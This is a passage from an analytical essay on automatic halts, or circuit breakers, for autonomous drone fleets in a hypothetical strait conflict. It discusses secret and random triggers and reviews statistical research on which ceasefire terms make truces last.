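This trigger catches the flash war at 400 weapons a minute, before it reaches the old limit of 500, and it doesn't interrupt a battle that both sides chose to fight. But if the rate of fire rises by 20 weapons a minute each minute, the standard deviation stays at 28, so the rate could climb from 20 to 1,000 in 49 minutes without a halt.

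It is also easier to set off on a quiet day. After four minutes with no firing, a single burst of 252 weapons is enough, which takes 63 motorboats. Passing a limit of 500 weapons would take 126 motorboats. If Blue and Red used both triggers, Red could choose whichever was easier to set off.

The model's prediction may not hold in war either. An investor who fears a halt can sell early in small amounts, without making the price jump. A missile salvo is itself a jump in the level of fighting, so a commander who fired early would bring this kind of halt closer too.

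### Military objections to secrecy

A secret trigger suits a unilateral halt better than a mutual one. Blue and Red can't agree to stop at a limit that one of them won't reveal. If they share the limit, it is secret only from outsiders. That would make it harder for a third party to trigger a halt in both fleets, but it would not prevent Red from exploiting the halt. Inspectors would also need to know the limit to check that the drones obeyed it.

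Just as a European exchange gives its settings to a regulator, Blue could leave its limit in a sealed file with a neutral body, which would open it after a halt. Red could then check that Blue had stopped at its registered limit and not because it was losing. This would help settle the argument afterwards, but Red would have to decide how to respond to the halt before anyone opened the file.

Secrecy can also defeat part of a circuit breaker's purpose. Subrahmanyam thought the mere possibility of a halt might make trading firms design their algorithms more carefully, but that works only if they know a halt is possible. Similarly, a commander who has never heard of Blue's circuit breaker won't hold fire because of it. Blue would do better to announce that it has one, even if it hides the limit that triggers it.

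Either side might also misread an unexplained halt. If Blue's drones suddenly break off and start to circle, Red may think they are regrouping for an ambush and fire first, or think they have malfunctioned and attack while it can. Blue's own crews might also assume a malfunction and override the halt, especially if the same rate of fire had not triggered one the day before.

Frankfurt avoids this confusion by telling traders when an interruption has begun, although it hides the limits. Under a mutual halt, Blue and Red would also need to announce when a halt has begun. If only Blue halts, Red would also learn from an announcement that it is a good time to attack. Blue might then prefer to say nothing and keep the halted drones flying their usual patrols, accepting that Red may misread what it sees.

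### Publishing the rule but not the moment

Blue and Red could instead publish the rule and leave the moment to chance. No military or arms control proposal for an automatic pause seems to discuss this, but strategists have used the same idea elsewhere. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed a treaty inspector who can make fewer inspections than there are opportunities to cheat, and so does best to choose the times at random. Schelling had written in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) about threats that leave something to chance, where both sides know the danger is growing but not when disaster will strike. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy called for American forces to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable", though this referred to where they deploy.

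A random trigger could reduce the rush to fire early. For example, say Red's commander is again planning a strike for dusk, and is better off firing now if the chance of a halt before dusk exceeds 0.3. The commander expects the two fleets' combined fire to rise by another 30 weapons a minute by then. If everyone knows the limit is 500, the commander is better off firing early as soon as the rate passes 470, because a halt is then certain.

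Now suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 400 to 600, and nobody knows where. If there has been no halt by the time the rate reaches *r*, which is at least 400, the chance of one before dusk is

30 / (600 − *r*).

At 450 this is only 20 percent. It passes 30 percent when the rate goes above 500, but half the time the halt will have started before then. The random limit therefore confines the rush to about half of such crises. The danger returns near the top of the range because a halt that hasn't happened yet must happen soon.

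Blue and Red could avoid that by giving each increase of one weapon a minute above 400 the same chance of triggering the halt, say half a percent. A rise of 30 would then carry a 14 percent risk of a halt however high the rate already was, so firing early would never give an advantage. But the rate would have a 10 percent chance of reaching 860 without a halt. A firm upper limit would prevent that, but it would bring back the rush to fire just below the limit.

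Both fleets also need the same random result at the same time, and neither should be able to control it. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people who don't trust each other can toss a fair coin by telephone. In the strait, each side could choose a number from 0 to 99 every minute and send it in a sealed form that it can't change later. Both sides then reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. If the published chance of a halt at that rate of fire is 50 percent, a halt begins if the result is below 50. For example, if Blue chose 61 and Red chose 87, the total is 148, so the result is 48 and both fleets stop.

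The weak point is when the two sides reveal their numbers. Red could wait for Blue's number, work out the result and withhold its own number if the result was unfavourable. Red can stay silent or jam the link to stop both fleets if a missing number counts as a halt, or to keep them fighting if it doesn't. A neutral computer could draw the number instead, provided that both sides trusted it and could still receive its signal through the jamming.

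A random trigger also delays the halt. If the halt has a 50 percent chance of triggering each minute, a flash war has a 25 percent chance of still running after two minutes. The chance of a halt should therefore be very high once the fighting is intense, even though that makes the halt easier to predict.

The exchanges also randomise the end of a halt, but 30 seconds would matter little in the strait, adding only 1.25 kilometres to the 37 that Red's drones can cover in fifteen minutes. Blue could instead end its halt at a random moment between five and 25 minutes, which still averages fifteen. A strike that needs twelve minutes would then finish before the halt ended 65 percent of the time, instead of every time. But a strike that needs twenty minutes, too slow for a fixed fifteen-minute halt, would finish in time 25 percent of the time.

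## Which ceasefire terms make truces last: the statistical evidence

Hiding or randomising a trigger makes a halt harder to exploit before it starts, but does little to stop Red from attacking afterwards. Preventing that depends on the terms of the halt, such as how far apart the two sides must stay and what happens to a side that cheats. Political scientists have compared past ceasefires to see which terms keep wars from restarting. Truces between states seem to last longer when the armies move well apart and somebody monitors them. But the samples are small, and no study can fully separate the effect of the terms from the reasons the two sides accepted them.

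### Ceasefires between states

Fortna's *Peace Time* (2018, first published in 2004) examines why some ceasefires between states hold and others fail. According to a RAND study by Charap and colleagues, the sample was 48 ceasefires in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Fortna compared how long peace lasted under different terms, controlling for factors such as the countries' history of conflict and types of government. Fortna's earlier article, *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), explains that terms might matter because they can change the incentives to attack, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions and keep accidents from escalating.

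Strong agreements markedly reduced the risk of another war. Individual terms fared as follows, by Charap and colleagues' account.

| Term | What happened to the peace |
|---|---|
| Troops at least 2 km apart | Almost always lasted |
| Partial or limited demilitarised zone | Broke down in every case |
| Withdrawal to the prewar line | Tended to be unstable |
| Withdrawal behind the prewar line | Lasted in every case |
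| Joint commission of the two sides | Tended to last longer |
| Continued mediation by a third party | Broke down more often |
| New peacekeeping force | Tended to last longer |
| More detailed text | Tended to last longer |

Separating the two sides' troops may help a truce last. After their 1965 war, for example, Indian and Pakistani troops stood less than 30 yards apart in some places, and fighting resumed. Outside guarantees may also help, but they are so rare between states that there are few cases to compare.

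A sample of 48 ceasefires is too small for this many comparisons. Suppose 12 of them had a particular term and 2 of those failed, while 12 of the other 36 failed. The term would seem to halve the failure rate, from 33 percent to 17 percent. But even if it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour nearly one time in four. Fortna urges caution for this reason, and because terms are often adopted together. A country that accepts a wide demilitarised zone may also accept peacekeepers to patrol it, so it is hard to tell which of them kept the peace.

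Larger samples have given mixed results. Charap and colleagues describe a study by Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter that expanded the sample to 188 ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. In that study, the overall strength of an agreement had no effect on how long peace lasted, but on-site verification and aerial surveillance did. Michaela Mattes studied 125 territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995 and found that demilitarised zones and military inspections helped.

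These findings are compatible, because a measure of overall strength combines terms that work and terms that don't. But testing terms one at a time can produce false positives. If a researcher tests ten useless terms, each at the usual 5 percent standard, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to have an effect.

### Ceasefires under outside pressure

In 2005, Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen reanalysed the wars Fortna had studied and put less weight on the terms. They found that well-designed terms can't stop a country from resuming a war if it expects to gain a better settlement by fighting. Truces lasted longer when the battles had consistently favoured one side, and failed more often when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop. In Charap and colleagues' account of the argument, outside pressure can produce a settlement that doesn't match what the two sides expected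 from the war. When the pressure fades, as it usually does, one side no longer finds the settlement acceptable.

An automatic halt would stop a war much earlier than any mediator could. If Red set out to seize an island, stopping both fleets after one minute changes neither what Red wants nor what it thinks it can win, so it will probably try again. If the fighting began because a drone misread a ship's turn, neither side was trying to win anything, and there may be nothing to renegotiate. Werner and Yuen's result therefore counts against using a circuit breaker to stop a deliberate attack, but much less against using one to interrupt an accident.

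The kind of pressure third parties apply also seems to matter. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) covers ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, and military pressure with longer peace. Economic pressure had no long-run effect, but most of it came together with diplomatic sanctions, so the study provides little evidence about its effect alone. If the pattern holds for automatic halts, a neighbour would protect a halt in the strait better by sending warships than by issuing diplomatic statements.

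### Ceasefires in civil wars

ETH Zurich's figures on motives come from the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, the largest of its kind, which covers 2,202 civil war ceasefires. There were 20 per conflict on average, so about 95 percent of them (all but the last in each conflict) were followed by another. Some of these truces ended on schedule and others covered only one town, so the 95 percent isn't a failure rate, but it does show that a single ceasefire rarely ends a civil war.

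Bara, Clayton and Rustad (2021) report in *Understanding Ceasefires* that about 70 percent of ceasefires in this dataset have no provisions for monitoring or verification. They add that monitored ceasefires tend to last longer. Part of the difference may come from what the parties wanted, because a truce meant to last only a few days is unlikely to get observers.

In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher try to explain such differences by sorting ceasefires into three classes, according to the bargaining problem the parties face at that stage of the war. In a cessation of hostilities, the parties promise to stop fighting but do little to verify compliance. A preliminary ceasefire adds ways to verify it, such as monitors. A definitive ceasefire comes near the end of a peace process and includes steps such as disarmament. Clayton and Sticher combined the terms of all written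 civil war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 with data on violence from Uppsala University. They argue that both the class of a ceasefire and its terms affect how well it suspends the violence.

An automatic halt looks most like a cessation of hostilities, the simplest of these classes. Its terms could be as detailed as those of a preliminary ceasefire, but only if Blue and Red had agreed on them beforehand.

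Deciding whether a ceasefire has failed can be difficult. Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, checked the deaths that the Uppsala data attribute to fighting between Colombia's government and the FARC from July 2015 to November 2016. For one government death in July 2015, a search of news archives found only a single sentence in one article. If a researcher treats the first death as the end of a ceasefire, the ceasefire's recorded length can depend on a sentence like that.

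### Do flexible terms help?

Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, read the texts of 50 civil war ceasefires from 1989 to 2008 and gave each a flexibility score from 0 to 5. An agreement earned one point for each of these features:

- The parties could amend a particular part of it.
- They could amend the whole agreement.
- They planned further talks on its details.
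- They planned talks on other issues.
- It did not declare itself binding.

Park then used news reports to find the date of the first armed violation, and estimated the hazard, the risk that a ceasefire that has held so far breaks down on a given day. Each additional point raised the hazard by 32 percent when counting days from the signing, and by 46 percent when counting from the time the ceasefire took effect. The 32 percent estimate is only weakly significant.

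Suppose a ceasefire has a constant 1 percent chance of breaking down each day, which gives it a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 days. One additional point raises the daily hazard by 46 percent and reduces the chance of lasting 30 days to 64 percent. With three additional points instead of one, that chance is 39 percent.

Park argues that planned talks give each side a reason to improve its position by force before the talks start. The Syrian ceasefire of December 2016, for instance, was meant to prepare for negotiations the following month. Flexibility works better in trade agreements than in ceasefires. A country can forgive an occasional breach of a trade agreement because it expects to keep dealing with its partner, but a rebel group that has disarmed may not survive the first breach of a ceasefire.

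The score is a rough measure, though. Only nine of the 50 agreements stated that they were binding, so the lack of that statement accounts for 41 of the sample's 104 points. Park also warns against treating the result as proof of cause, because agreements signed during a war were more likely to contain flexible terms and would probably have failed sooner anyway.

To make an agreement for Ukraine more flexible, Charap and colleagues recommend setting conditions, such as repeated violations, that would automatically start a renegotiation. Minsk-2 had no such conditions. Park's result suggests that a side that dislikes the terms could cause violations to reopen them. Blue and Red could reduce this danger by reviewing their halt rules on a fixed date, regardless of what had happened in the strait.

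### The selection problem

Countries choose their own ceasefire terms, so agreements with strong terms may differ from the rest in other ways that affect whether peace lasts. This can make the terms look more or less effective than they are.

In a hypothetical set of 100 ceasefires, half are easy cases and half are hard ones. With weak terms, 20 percent of the easy cases and 80 percent of the hard ones fail. Strong terms halve both rates. Fifty of the ceasefires have strong terms. In one scenario, 40 of those 50 are hard cases, and in another, 40 are easy cases.

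| | Strong terms mostly in hard cases | Strong terms mostly in easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with strong terms | 34% | 16% |
| Failures with weak terms | 32% | 68% |

Strong terms halve the risk in both columns. But a researcher who didn't account for how hard the cases were would conclude from the first column that strong terms have no effect, and would greatly overestimate their effect from the second.

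Fortna found that states usually adopt stronger terms when peace is hardest to keep, so a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate how well the terms work. Some critics argue the opposite, that only states already committed to peace sign strong agreements. Both could be true. Two countries with a long history of war look like a hard case, but exhaustion may lead both governments to sign strong terms and also to keep the peace. Controlling for past wars can't correct for that unmeasured exhaustion.

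The other studies have the same difficulty. Pechenkina matched ceasefires under outside pressure with the most similar ones without it, and the results held, but matching can only account for features that researchers have recorded. Werner and Yuen accounted for how the war had gone. Park controlled for the type of government, the number of parties and whether the war had already ended. Clayton and Sticher's ceasefire classes at least help avoid comparing a holiday truce with a final settlement.

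Selection also affects which wars have ceasefires. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) argue in *Costs and Cover* that parties are more willing to accept a ceasefire when violence is intense. Violence often falls from a peak with or without a ceasefire, so comparing the weeks before and after can overstate the ceasefire's effect. Sticher and Vuković (2021) write in *Bargaining in intrastate conflicts* that some of the aims behind ceasefires fuel the conflict.

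Military simulations could avoid much of the problem. Blue's navy could run 200 simulated crises, assign the terms of each halt at random, and count how often the officers playing Red attacked. The terms would then not depend on how much the officers wanted peace, but the officers would have nothing real at stake, which is a serious weakness.

### What each term does against an opponent

Separating the forces protects best against a strike during a halt, because the attacker has to cross the gap. A soldier walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes to cross the 2-kilometre gap in Fortna's results, while a drone at 150 kilometres an hour takes 48 seconds. To give Blue the same 24 minutes against drones, the gap would have to be 60 kilometres, much wider than the strait. Against missiles at 600 metres a second, it would have to be 864 kilometres. Charap and colleagues also warn that drones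 and long-range weapons may require a much wider zone in Ukraine than past cases suggest.

Separating the forces does little to prevent a last-minute offensive unless it also makes the attacker give up what it gained. Withdrawal behind the prewar line would do this, and it has the best record in Fortna's study. But few governments will give up land they held before the war, and those that do may already have decided not to fight again. Separation can also help a side rearm, because depots far from the front are harder to watch.

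Monitoring works best against rearming, because inspectors get repeated chances to discover it. Suppose Red hides extra drones in one of ten warehouses and inspectors visit four at random each month. They have a 40 percent chance of finding the drones in the first month and a 78 percent chance within three months. A fifteen-minute halt would be too short for them to reach even one warehouse.

Monitoring protects Blue against a strike only to the extent that Blue can arrange a defence after the warning. It may also delay the ceasefire, giving both sides longer to attack. Tajikistan's government and its opponents signed a truce on 17 September 1994 that would begin only once United Nations observers had deployed. Park recounts that it took effect 33 days later, on 20 October. Having observers in place before the signing would avoid that delay.

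Monitors may also be ineffective once they are sent. Bara and colleagues describe a study of the United Nations mission in Hodeidah, Yemen, which largely failed to stop the violence, partly because the agreement it monitored was poor. Monitoring can even encourage some violations. Charap and colleagues cite recent work by Aly Verjee, who argues that a party may break a ceasefire knowing that monitors will notice, to send a signal or test the reaction. In the strait, Red could fire one shot to learn how quickly Blue responds.

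When monitors can also say who was responsible for a violation, the victim has an alternative to firing back, and it is harder for a side to invent a violation as an excuse for its own attack. Attribution discourages a strike only if a penalty follows, and none did under Minsk-2. It does little against an offensive launched just before the ceasefire takes effect, which breaks no rule, or against rearming that the agreement allows. Wrong attribution can make matters worse. Bara and colleagues summarise a study of two ceasefires in the Philippines in which Claudia Wiehler found that mistaken or disproportionate retaliation can escalate violence.

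The evidence on joint commissions seems contradictory. Fortna found that peace between states lasted longer with them, and El Salvador and Honduras used one to help settle their border dispute after 1980. But Park found no effect in civil wars. Parties violated 90 percent of the agreements that provided for joint committees, half of those within 11 days of taking effect.

However, Fortna looked at whether the countries went back to war, while Park recorded when the first armed violation happened. If a commission settles a hundred shootings and so prevents a war, Fortna would count the truce as a success, but Park would count it as a failure. Some of Park's committees may also never have met, because the data cover only what the agreements promised. A commission is therefore better suited to containing small violations than to preventing the first one. It can do little about a surprise strike,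 but it can question a build-up if its members are allowed to inspect the other side's bases.

Penalties can deter a strike and rearming if the agreement forbids both and someone is willing to impose the penalty. In Park's study, a promise that a third party would enforce the ceasefire reduced the hazard by nearly 80 percent, though parties still violated half of the agreements with such a promise. After accounting for flexible terms, the estimated reduction is still 70 to 74 percent, but it is no longer statistically significant. Park's conclusion that the effect disappears is too strong, because the sample is too small to distinguish a large effect from none.

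A guarantor's threat may need to stay credible for years or decades. In 1975 the United States promised Israel "remedial action" if Egypt violated its agreement with Israel, and Egypt and Israel made peace four years later. The European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and it lasted 75 years, until Germany invaded. Britain then went to war partly to uphold its promise. Danneman (2013) argues in *Committing to Bargain* that outsiders can also threaten to punish parties that negotiate in bad faith, which discourages them from using peace talks as cover for rearming.

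A last-minute offensive is hard to punish because the ceasefire has not yet begun. In Park's sample, the parties fought between the signing and the effective time in 31 percent of the agreements they eventually violated. Park thinks they may have been trying to gain ground before the deadline. But the parties signed most of the agreements during a war, so some of the fighting was probably just the war continuing. A penalty that applied from signing would cover this period, though it would in effect move the deadline to the signing.

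Limiting a halt's duration gives Red less time to strike and almost none to rearm, and it weakens the incentive to attack before the halt begins. The statistical studies provide no direct evidence on this, because none covers halts lasting minutes. Park's smallest unit of time is a day. Eight of the 50 ceasefires broke down on the day they took effect, so the first day was far more dangerous than a typical later one, and an automatic halt would fall entirely within it.

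### Which terms could work at machine speed

Most of these terms have a part that machines could carry out during a short halt and a part that takes people much longer.

| Term | What machines could do quickly | What takes people hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Turn drones back | Agree where each side must go |
| Monitoring | Share positions and shot counts | Inspect ships and warehouses |
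| Attribution | Record who fired | Decide whether anyone ordered it |
| Joint commission | Exchange standard messages | Settle a dispute |
| Penalty | Seize a deposit | Impose sanctions or send forces |
| Duration | Run a timer | Decide whether to extend the halt |

Drones can turn around within seconds, but withdrawing them would use up much of a fifteen-minute halt. Keeping opposing drones apart before a crisis would be more useful, because the gap would already exist when the halt began.

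Automatic monitoring is the most promising of these measures, given the evidence for aerial surveillance. Charap and colleagues estimate that the front in Ukraine would need about 330,000 peacekeepers at the ratios of past missions, so they recommend that monitors rely heavily on sensors. They argue that the monitors need their own sensors, even though both armies have plenty, because neither side will trust the other's. The strait would need neutral sensors for the same reason. A network of radars and cameras could show both fleets within seconds whether the other had stopped, but it could not detect whether Red was loading missiles below deck.

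Sensors could also show where a missile came from, but not whether a commander ordered the launch, a crew made a mistake or someone had hacked the launcher. If software seized a deposit as soon as the sensors reported a violation, a third party could punish Red by faking one. Blue and Red could instead have the software freeze the money and let a joint commission decide who should lose it. Red might still attack if it expected to win the strait before the commission met.

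People would also have to agree on most of the terms before any crisis. According to Clayton and colleagues, political leaders in civil wars usually set the purpose and scope of a ceasefire, and military experts work out the technical details. Charap and colleagues advise starting on the design long before negotiations begin. An automatic halt would make this early start necessary, because the fifteen minutes would be over before experts could work out the details.
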